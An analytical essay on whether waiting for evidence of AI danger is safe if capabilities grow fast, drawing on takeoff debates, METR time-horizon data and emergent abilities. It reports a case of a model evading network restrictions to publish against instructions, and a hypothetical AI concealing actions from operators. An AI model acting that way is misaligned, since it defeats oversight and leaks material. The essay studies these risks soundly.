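# Waiting for Evidence of AI Danger When Capabilities Grow Fast

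## The experiment-first stance and the five conditions it needs

The experiment-first stance is the view that people should wait for experimental or observed evidence of a danger from artificial intelligence (AI) before believing in it or taking costly action against it. Many machine learning scientists, AI developers and policymakers hold some version of this view. The dangers in question are severe. People might use AI to make weapons they could not otherwise make, or a system much more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never intended and resist correction. (Work on getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals is called alignment.) No catastrophe of this size has happened, so the case for costly action today must rest partly on argument, and people who hold the stance say argument is not enough.

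Whether that answer is safe depends on how the danger would arrive. If the first signs come early and do little harm, people can learn from them and respond. If AI systems gain ability very quickly, there may be little time between the first clear sign and the catastrophe. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or when its effect on the world accelerates sharply. They have long disagreed about how takeoff is likely to unfold. Below, "fast gains" means growth in capability that is quick in calendar time, whether smooth or not, and "abrupt gains" means jumps well above the previous trend, whatever the average speed.

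### Evidence and argument

Empirical evidence of AI danger comes from capability tests, laboratory demonstrations and incidents in use. A capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do when left alone. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI's statement of principles, describes building these tests around a threat model, an account of how a given harm might happen, and then measuring the abilities that harm would require. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers put a model in a contained setting and watch how it behaves, for example whether it deceives its operator or breaks a rule to finish a task. An incident is misconduct or harmful use that occurs in real work.

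A case from 2026 shows how these affect one another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. Once, it got around restrictions meant to keep it off the outside network and published a result on a public site, despite instructions to report only internally. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session, whereas older controls had checked one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier episodes, the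 new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI had quickly withdrawn the public posting, but by then other people had seen the technique and used it in their own work.

A conceptual argument reaches a conclusion about a system nobody has built by reasoning from general premises. A short example appears in MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay by a single author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). The essay argues that more intelligent minds have a powerful strategic advantage over less intelligent ones, and notes that many species of large animals died out at around the time humans reached their region.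 It concludes that an AI much more intelligent than people would hold the same advantage over them. The evidence spans 50,000 years but includes no observation of such an AI. The author replies that nobody is obliged to run an experiment that would probably kill everyone.

Informed people disagree about how far to trust such reasoning. In the talk *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) attributes much of the disagreement among experts about artificial superintelligence to different thresholds for conviction. Some want direct proof of catastrophe, while others, including Nielsen, find toy models and rules of thumb compelling enough for deep concern. He compares this to the early dispute over global warming, in which Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and consensus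 came in the 1980s and 1990s. Neither side was foolish, but the question took most of a century to settle, and a fast takeoff would allow far less time.

### Three forms of the stance

Scientists who take this stance usually believe only what somebody has shown. Brooks (2017), a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, complained that whenever he doubted predictions of all-powerful AI, people told him he did not understand how powerful it would be. He said this was not an argument, because nobody knows how to build such a machine, so nobody knows its limits, and no one can refute a claim about a thing without known limits. He was also calm because he expected annoying machines to come first, then grumpy ones, then somewhat less intelligent but belligerent ones, long before any superintelligence that wanted to be rid of people. People would adjust the machines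 and their own world along the way.

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, turned the same attitude into a procedure. In a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, he proposed several "canaries", or warning signs that superintelligence was near. They were AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars at human level, AI doctors, and an AI assistant able to hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic. He argued that until one of these appeared, worry about AI catastrophe was a distraction from existing problems such as discrimination in credit scoring. Once one did, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and settle which lines AI must not cross. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, reproduces the article with objections. The best of them is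 that a canary cannot both signal that human-level AI is close and leave ample time before it arrives. Any current chatbot can hold the dialogue that Etzioni had in mind, so by his own test the time for designing off-switches, whose length he did not specify, has begun.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) is a recent example from outside machine learning. It challenges the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both of which foresee superintelligence destroying or displacing humanity. Their reasoning starts with an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. This leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, checks this chain against the record of 2023 to 2025 and does not find the phenomena it requires. Their absence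 counts against anyone who expected them by 2025, but it counts for little against someone who expects the explosion to come late and suddenly, because that person would also have predicted their absence.

Developers use the stance as a working method. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a founding statement from the company that makes the Claude models, argues that the space of possible systems, failures and remedies is too large to explore "from the armchair alone". It says pure theorists tend to focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. It concludes that safety researchers need constant contact with real models, especially the most advanced ones, because large models are qualitatively different from small ones and some of the worst problems may appear only near human level.

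Anthropic treats missing evidence in nearly the opposite way from Brooks. It describes a range of possible worlds, from optimistic ones, where existing safety techniques are nearly sufficient, to pessimistic ones, where nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people. A pessimistic world might look just like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists, and the indications "may be sudden and hard to spot". The company concludes that it should always act as though it may be in a pessimistic world until it has sufficient evidence that it is not. This rule requires proof of safety rather than the proof of danger Brooks asks for, so a developer that followed it strictly would sometimes have to stop without knowing of any failure.

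OpenAI explicitly bases its method on a view of how AI progresses. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human cognitive work, to arrive in a single discontinuous moment. On that view, the only way to practise is to treat today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one, and releasing systems step by step, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, helps safety. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also favours a gradual transition because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place.

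Critics quickly attacked this premise. MIRI's author points out that "continuous" means only that progress follows the trend one would have extrapolated, and a trend can be both predictable and extremely steep. OpenAI itself expects a post-AGI world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s, and expects the transformation to start within a few years. The author reads this as a forecast of centuries of change within a few years, which goes a little beyond OpenAI's words, since the company dated only the start. Even so, smooth progress does not guarantee enough time to respond. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long believed in a gradual takeoff, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Miles Brundage, who formerly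 led policy research at OpenAI, had a different complaint, reported by Fortune (2025). He thought the statement tipped the company towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

For policymakers, the question is what burden of proof a law must meet. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and set up a state board to oversee them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". But he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that the state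 could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The veto is a mixed case because Newsom accepted that the danger was real but asked for evidence that this remedy fitted it. His own warning that smaller models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, was a conceptual argument with no experiment behind it. Wiener replied in a statement published by the California State Senate that any suggestion the bill lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd".

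### The case for it

People who reason about AI without experiments have a poor record. Brooks notes that enthusiasts overestimated AI in the 1960s and 1980s, and he thought they were doing so again in 2017. For example, he cites a forecast that robots would cut the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States from a million to 50,000 within ten to twenty years, made when no robots were doing the job. If governments had acted on every such forecast, they would have wasted a lot of money.

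Sceptics' forecasts have been no better, though. In the same essay, Brooks observed that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and he took this as a sign that AI able to improve AI was very far away. Nine years later, the result that OpenAI's long-running model published without permission was a better way to train a small language model. Nielsen recalls that Admiral Leahy, speaking, he said, as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. A history of bad forecasts is a reason to be very uncertain about what AI will do and when, and it does not particularly support the forecast that nothing drastic will happen soon.

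The argument from remedies and the argument from forecasts are usually made together, but the argument from remedies seems stronger to me because people can correctly forecast a danger and still not know what to do about it.

Anthropic expects methods for detecting and fixing safety problems to be extremely hard to plan in advance. It notes that some of these methods work only on large models, so nobody could have tested them earlier. A law built on an untested remedy can also do harm. Newsom worried that SB 1047 would give the public a false sense of security.

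Another argument for experimenting first comes from the history of engineering. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) is critical of this approach, but begins by granting that in most technical fields people try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. Nielsen calls this just-in-time safety. He counts asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change among its hard cases, but thinks that for each of these there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame.

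Wentworth replies that if trial and error can handle AI, people will probably survive whatever they believe about it beforehand. The cases worth worrying about are therefore those where trial and error fails, and a good average record across other technologies is little evidence about them. One of his examples of such failure is leaded petrol. Engines ran more smoothly on it, and no laboratory test would have exposed the damage, because the test would have had to run for decades at large scale. Another is a software company that pays its programmers to reduce the error messages on a manager's screen. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human approval similarly removes some faults and makes the rest harder to see.

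### Waiting and seeking

"Follow the evidence" can mean waiting to act until evidence turns up, or seeking evidence by running experiments now. Etzioni's canaries are a case of waiting, since people only have to watch them. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses the same image for a method of seeking evidence, in which experts are systematically questioned to identify early warning signs of transformative AI progress in advance. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* goes further and says that experimental results could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems able to improve themselves.

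The objection from speed is much stronger against waiting for evidence than against seeking it. A warning sign is any observation that gives evidence of a danger before the danger can do irreversible harm. Lead time runs from the first such sign to the point after which the harm cannot be undone. Response time is what people need to notice the sign, agree on what it means, decide what to do, and put a remedy in place. Those who wait start responding only after the sign has appeared, and fast capability gains shorten the lead time without shortening the response time. Those who seek evidence can provoke a failure in the laboratory before it happens outside, which brings the first sign forward, and they may have part of a remedy ready by then. The LessWrong response to Etzioni argues that, by the logic of his canaries, a government could leave its disease control agency unfunded until a local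 outbreak began to spread.

Seeking evidence through experiments can create risks. Anthropic admits that it faces a hard trade-off, because if safety research needs the most advanced models, somebody has to build them, and the research may then speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. A developer that learns about a model by releasing it also exposes the public to the model's risks, whereas OpenAI's trial of its long-running model exposed mainly OpenAI. A company can also run experiments all year while postponing every costly precaution until one of them yields overwhelming proof, which is close to what Brundage feared. The objection about speed would then apply in full, because the company would still be waiting for evidence before acting.

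### The five conditions

Waiting for evidence before taking burdensome action does no harm if no serious danger lies ahead, but if one does, waiting is safe only when all of the following conditions hold.

1. Danger appears in weaker form first. Brooks's procession of annoying, grumpy and belligerent machines is a picture of this condition. An abrupt gain could take AI past the weak and visible stage between one model and the next.

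2. Early failures are survivable. OpenAI could cut off its model's access, though it could not recall the technique the model had published. With fast gains, the first serious failure may come from a system already strong enough to do irreversible harm.

3. Lead time exceeds response time. Etzioni's "ample time" assumes as much. Fast gains shorten the lead time while laws and institutions change at their usual pace.

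4. Lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The larger the jump from the systems people have studied to the one they face, the less those studies may be worth.

5. People act on what they see. Nielsen expects that in the near term people will solve many AI problems as they arise, and that those who worry about catastrophe will mostly keep seeming wrong. Fast gains leave less time to overcome that confidence, and they make a pause more expensive for whoever pauses first.

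The stance needs all five conditions to hold, so moderate confidence in each can leave little confidence in all of them together. Suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all five hold would be about 59 per cent if they were independent, and 90 per cent if they always held or failed together. The true figure depends on how closely they are linked, and speed is one link because it affects all five.

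## Fast gains, abrupt gains and the time left to respond

How early a warning sign appears depends on how takeoff unfolds. Debates about takeoff often don't distinguish between its speed, continuity and visibility. Visibility is how much outsiders know about the best systems, including those a company has built but not released.

The speed and abruptness of gains can vary separately. An ability that doubles every month without leaving its trend improves quickly but smoothly. One that stays flat for ten years and then jumps improves abruptly, although its average speed is low. Either kind of gain could happen inside a company that doesn't disclose it.

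On some measures, AI progress jumped and then sped up around 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The jump left anyone who had planned by the old trend with less time to respond than they expected, and the faster improvement reduced that time further every month. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on programming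 and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Whether a gain counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI ability with equal steps, like a thermometer's, so a large gain on one benchmark may be a small one on another. This problem doesn't affect lead time, which is measured in months.

Smooth growth can also look sudden to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about progress on a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes.

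### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano set out the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 post, "Takeoff Speeds". He assumes that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, so if a company can build a world-transforming AI in a given year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one the year before. He also assumes that the slightly worse AI would have had almost as large an effect. He concludes that AI will have changed the world a great deal before anyone builds a system powerful enough to take it over.

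Christiano turned this conclusion into a test. A takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, growing roughly 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require about 19 per cent a year, which would be hard to overlook. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, which would fail this test, at about one in three.

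Even a takeoff that passes the test could take the world from roughly ordinary growth to a doubling every year in little more than four years. Christiano also thinks a gradual takeoff brings large effects sooner, because useful but limited systems speed up research and attract investment long before the powerful ones exist.

His main evidence is the history of technology. British output rose along a smooth exponential curve through the Industrial Revolution, and ships, computers and chess programs also improved incrementally. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has collected many histories of individual technologies, and the Astral Codex Ten essay cites them as evidence that steady improvement is the usual pattern. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. This record is a good reason to expect no jump in any particular technology, but it is less reassuring as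 a basis for safety policy, because the biggest exception is also the most destructive technology on the list.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Christiano in a 2021 debate. He accepts that something weaker always comes first but denies that it must come early enough to be useful. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, he noted, they had a pile of uranium that could almost sustain one. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. No one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. I think this is the most important reply for anyone who wants to wait for evidence, because Christiano's first premise establishes the order in which systems appear but not how much time separates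 them.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the weaker systems would visibly change the economy, because regulators may keep a technology off the market for years after it works. He has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. In that case, world output could grow as usual until the disaster, and somebody watching for it to double in four years would see nothing unusual.

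AI systems might also hide what they can do. Suppose an AI wants something its operators would forbid and can conceal 95 per cent of its actions from them. It will probably do nothing, because the other 5 per cent would give it away. A slightly better AI that can conceal everything has no such reason to hold back, so a small gain in ability would change its behaviour from harmless to dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of the debate on chimpanzees. Human brains have about four times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains. A similar increase from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees had changed little, yet humans went on to build nuclear weapons and spaceships. That change took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. If AI research since 1955 followed the same proportions, it would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. Christiano replied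 that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large and easy improvements in those abilities could accumulate unused, whereas AI companies want useful systems and will make every such improvement as soon as they can. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had still shown that a few small changes to a brain can open up a great many fields at once.

Christiano has the stronger argument about the analogy, since companies do train their models for usefulness. But the arrival of reasoning models shows that even companies trying hard can leave a large improvement unused for a while. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, argues that companies got the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 at almost no extra cost, without increasing their spending on computing any faster than before. The resulting jump was modest, but it is evidence against the idea that competition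 removes all such jumps.

A disagreement about AI that improves AI underlies all this. Yudkowsky imagines minds that think a million times faster than people, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds, and asks why they would need the usual year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. Christiano replies that before any AI is great at improving AI, some AI will be mediocre at it, and people will see growth speed up.

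If Christiano is right, people can experiment on systems somewhat below human level and persuade governments to act before the situation becomes desperate. If Yudkowsky is right, researchers have to prepare the necessary theory in advance, without trial and error. The experiment-first stance therefore works only if Christiano is roughly right and progress is slow enough in calendar time.

### How fast AI has been improving

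The most widely discussed measurements of speed come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals. The easiest tasks take a person about a second. One task, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes about an hour. Another, making a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster, takes eight hours.

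AI models then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and zero into one half. The model therefore has a 50 per cent chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50 per cent time horizon.

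GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes, more than 3,000 times as long. The horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). An exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted these results much better than a straight line. On this measure, progress was fast and fairly smooth.

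In January, METR (2026) published new estimates of the doubling time from a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was 196 days, still about seven months. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The older set of tasks also shows progress speeding up, but it gives longer doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods, so part of the change came from the choice of tasks.

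In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

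That 12-hour estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks. Its January set included 31 that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are still growing quickly and are getting harder to measure.

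The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

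Counting doublings also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this assumption fails for short tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so a model's time horizon can grow from 2 to 30 minutes with little real improvement. Above 30 minutes the assumption holds fairly well, at least for tasks of the lengths METR has tested.

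A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. METR compares them to what a new hire with no background knowledge could do in the same time. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The November update added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

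In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares projections from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also says OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections imply. Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses.

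How much this matters depends on the danger. Finding a flaw in software is the kind of task METR measures, because a computer can check whether the attack works. A plan that requires months of dealing with people and institutions is much more like the messy work in Naam's figures, and AI may be further from carrying it out than the benchmark suggests.

### Counting the months

If ability grows by doublings, a simple calculation gives the lead time:

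lead time = number of doublings between the warning level and the danger level × doubling time

Suppose people get a clear warning when AI reaches a time horizon of 8 hours, a working day, and the danger becomes irreversible at 160 hours, about a month of work. Nobody has shown that either figure is right. This twentyfold rise takes 4.3 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, people have about 30 months to respond. If it doubles every four months, they have about 17 months, and if it doubles every two, they have about 9.

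The doubling time may shrink. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 20 per cent less time than the last, the lead time is about 12 months. Even if the danger lay much further off, the lead time would stay below 20 months, because the doublings take 4 months, then 3.2, then 2.6 and so on, and their total never reaches 20. Physical limits would eventually break the pattern, but this might happen only after AI had passed the danger level.

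The table shows these cases and the effect of testing only every six months. The last column gives the lead time left if AI reaches the warning level just after one test and nobody notices until the next.

| Doubling time | Full lead time | Rise in ability between tests | Lead time left at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30 months | 1.8-fold | 24 months |
| 4 months | 17 months | 2.8-fold | 11 months |
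| 4 months at first, then 20% shorter each time | 12 months | 3.1-fold | 6 months |
| 2 months | 9 months | 8-fold | 3 months |

At a two-month doubling time, a model that scores just under 8 hours on one test could have a successor that scores 64 hours on the next test six months later. Growth would look like a jump to the testers even though it was smooth, because they had no chance to see anything in between.

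METR's doubling times give lead times of about 29 months for the 2019 to 2025 trend in the original paper, 19 months for models since 2023, and 13 months for models since 2024. Nobody knows which trend will hold. The LessWrong post on METR's figures predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, because companies cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as quickly as they have. It adds that AI could instead become useful enough in research to speed up growth. Some commenters noted that horizons at an 80 per cent success rate had grown more slowly than those at 50 per cent, which may mean that noise has inflated the latest 50 per cent figures.

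A real jump in ability reduces the number of doublings left. If a new training method makes AI four times as capable overnight, two of the 4.3 doublings disappear. At a four-month doubling time, that shortens the lead time by eight months. A twentyfold jump would remove the whole lead time.

Measurement error can have a similar effect. If METR's horizons are too low by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, a model that scores 8 hours has an actual horizon of about 18, and the lead time at a four-month doubling falls from 17 months to between 12 and 13. The wide interval around Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is a more serious problem. The model has not reached the illustrative warning level if its horizon is at the lower end, 5.3 hours, but it is only 1.3 doublings from the danger level if its horizon is at the upper end, 66 hours. People cannot determine from a single estimate this uncertain whether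 they have more than a year left or a few months.

The lead time is longer if real work is harder than the benchmark. Naam's comparison with OpenAI suggests it is 33 times harder, which would put a danger that depends on such work about five doublings further off. That adds about 20 months at a four-month doubling time, and more if ability on real work also grows more slowly.

The time left to respond also depends on how reliable an AI must be to pose a danger. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that, on the seven-month doubling trend, AI can do with 80 per cent reliability what it could do with 50 per cent reliability 14 months before. A danger that requires an AI to succeed on most attempts would therefore arrive some time after the 50 per cent horizon reaches the relevant length. This extra time is two doublings, so it shrinks to four months if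 the doubling time falls to two months. Some dangers allow no extra time, because an attacker who can try a hundred times unnoticed needs far less than 50 per cent reliability.

### The time a response takes

A response starts with noticing the warning sign, which takes at least as long as running a test. METR says that one time horizon evaluation typically takes one to two weeks or more. Its staff first get access to the model and find a setup that lets it perform well. They then run it six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory the runs take a day, but equipment fails and tasks need repairs. Language models help flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and human reviewers check these before METR publishes the result. More frequent tests would reduce the delay shown in the table, but they cost money, and METR says it does not have the capacity to measure every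 notable model. It listed no result for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among others.

Outsiders may notice even later. METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public, so each month that a company uses a model privately leaves the public a month less to respond. Even outsiders with close access may not be able to publish the evidence they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine confidential evidence on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave governments and rival experts to take the conclusions largely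 on trust, which is likely to slow agreement.

Agreeing on what a test result means can take much longer than running the test. METR first published a time horizon for GPT-5 in August 2025. In January 2026, its larger task set raised the estimate by 55 per cent, from 138 minutes to 214. The new figure was within the old margin of error, but it moved the estimate from below three hours to above it, which would matter to anyone who needed to know whether GPT-5 had passed that mark. METR and Naam disagree about a broader question, whether the trend is good evidence about real work, and more data may take years to settle it.

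METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the time left to respond. Suppose a model scores just below the warning level on one test and the next test comes six months later. That evaluation takes two weeks, and experts then take as long to agree on what the result means as METR took to revise its estimate for GPT-5. In total, this would take a little over 12 months. About six months of the illustrative lead time would remain for deciding and acting if progress followed the trend for models since 2023, but less than two weeks if it followed the trend since 2024.

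The time needed to decide and act depends mostly on who has to do it. A company can suspend its own model as soon as its managers agree, as OpenAI did with the long-running model that published a result without permission. A government that wants every company to stop has to write, pass and enforce a rule, and possibly persuade other governments to do the same. Yudkowsky used vaccines as an example in the 2021 debate. He said scientists could already design one in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so a faster laboratory would hardly have helped.

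People who cannot respond faster can try to act on an earlier sign. Suppose the response takes 12 months and the danger level is again 160 hours. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon doubles three times in those 12 months, so the response has to start when it is 20 hours. At a two-month doubling time, it doubles six times, so the response has to start at two and a half hours. By METR's revised estimate, GPT-5 had already passed that level when it came out in August 2025. If the response takes 24 months at the same two-month doubling time, it has to start at a horizon of a little over two minutes, when AI can do almost nothing that anyone would consider dangerous.

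## Whether dangerous abilities appear without warning

Calculations of lead time start from a warning level, which exists only if people can see a weaker form of the dangerous ability first. If a model can go from useless to good at something dangerous within one generation, there is no such level. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether this happens. The best recent evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, largely because it was so good at hacking.

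### Abilities that only larger models have

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They write that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They plotted published scores for five families of language models against the computing used to train them. On eight tests, scores stayed near chance while that computing grew many times over, then rose steeply.

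On a test of three-digit sums and two-digit products, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than chance, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

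A third test, Word in Context, shows why one model's failure should not be taken as a limit on what models trained with more computing can do. The largest GPT-3 model could not beat chance on it, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google then trained PaLM with about eight times as much computing and no major change of design, and PaLM did beat chance. Someone who had only GPT-3 to study would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though the experiment was sound.

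Wei and colleagues thought dangerous behaviour might arrive in the same way, and gave deception and harmful content as examples. They also noticed that smaller models later gained abilities first seen only in larger ones. Training a model to follow written instructions at first worked only on models with 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and OpenAI got it from one with 1.3 billion. This lends some support to Governor Newsom's worry about laws that cover only the largest models.

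### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the tests. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Suppose the chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer earns a mark only when all L of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, then

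chance of a mark = p^L

For a five-digit answer, raising p, the chance of getting each digit right, from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent raises the chance of a mark from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. For longer answers, the chance of a mark stays near zero until p is higher, then climbs more steeply.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing marking, the ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. They also made the tests much longer and found that even the smallest model did better than chance, though it succeeded too rarely for a short test to show this.

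"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed possible jumps in ability as models grew. Two methods accounted for more than 92 per cent of the jumps that other researchers had reported. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other marks multiple-choice answers right or wrong. Some of LaMDA's jumps disappeared under a score that accounted for the model's confidence. The paper also produced an apparent jump by changing how it scored small networks that compressed and rebuilt images. These networks improved smoothly with size, but they seemed to learn the skill all at once when the score counted only images with an error below a fixed cutoff.

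Schaeffer and his co-authors said they had not shown that emergent abilities are impossible, and others have since found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed during training on tests from MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. It scored the answers by accuracy and by two measures that give credit for partial confidence. All three scores started to improve only once the model's average error in predicting text had fallen below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet among the tasks where a jump remains.

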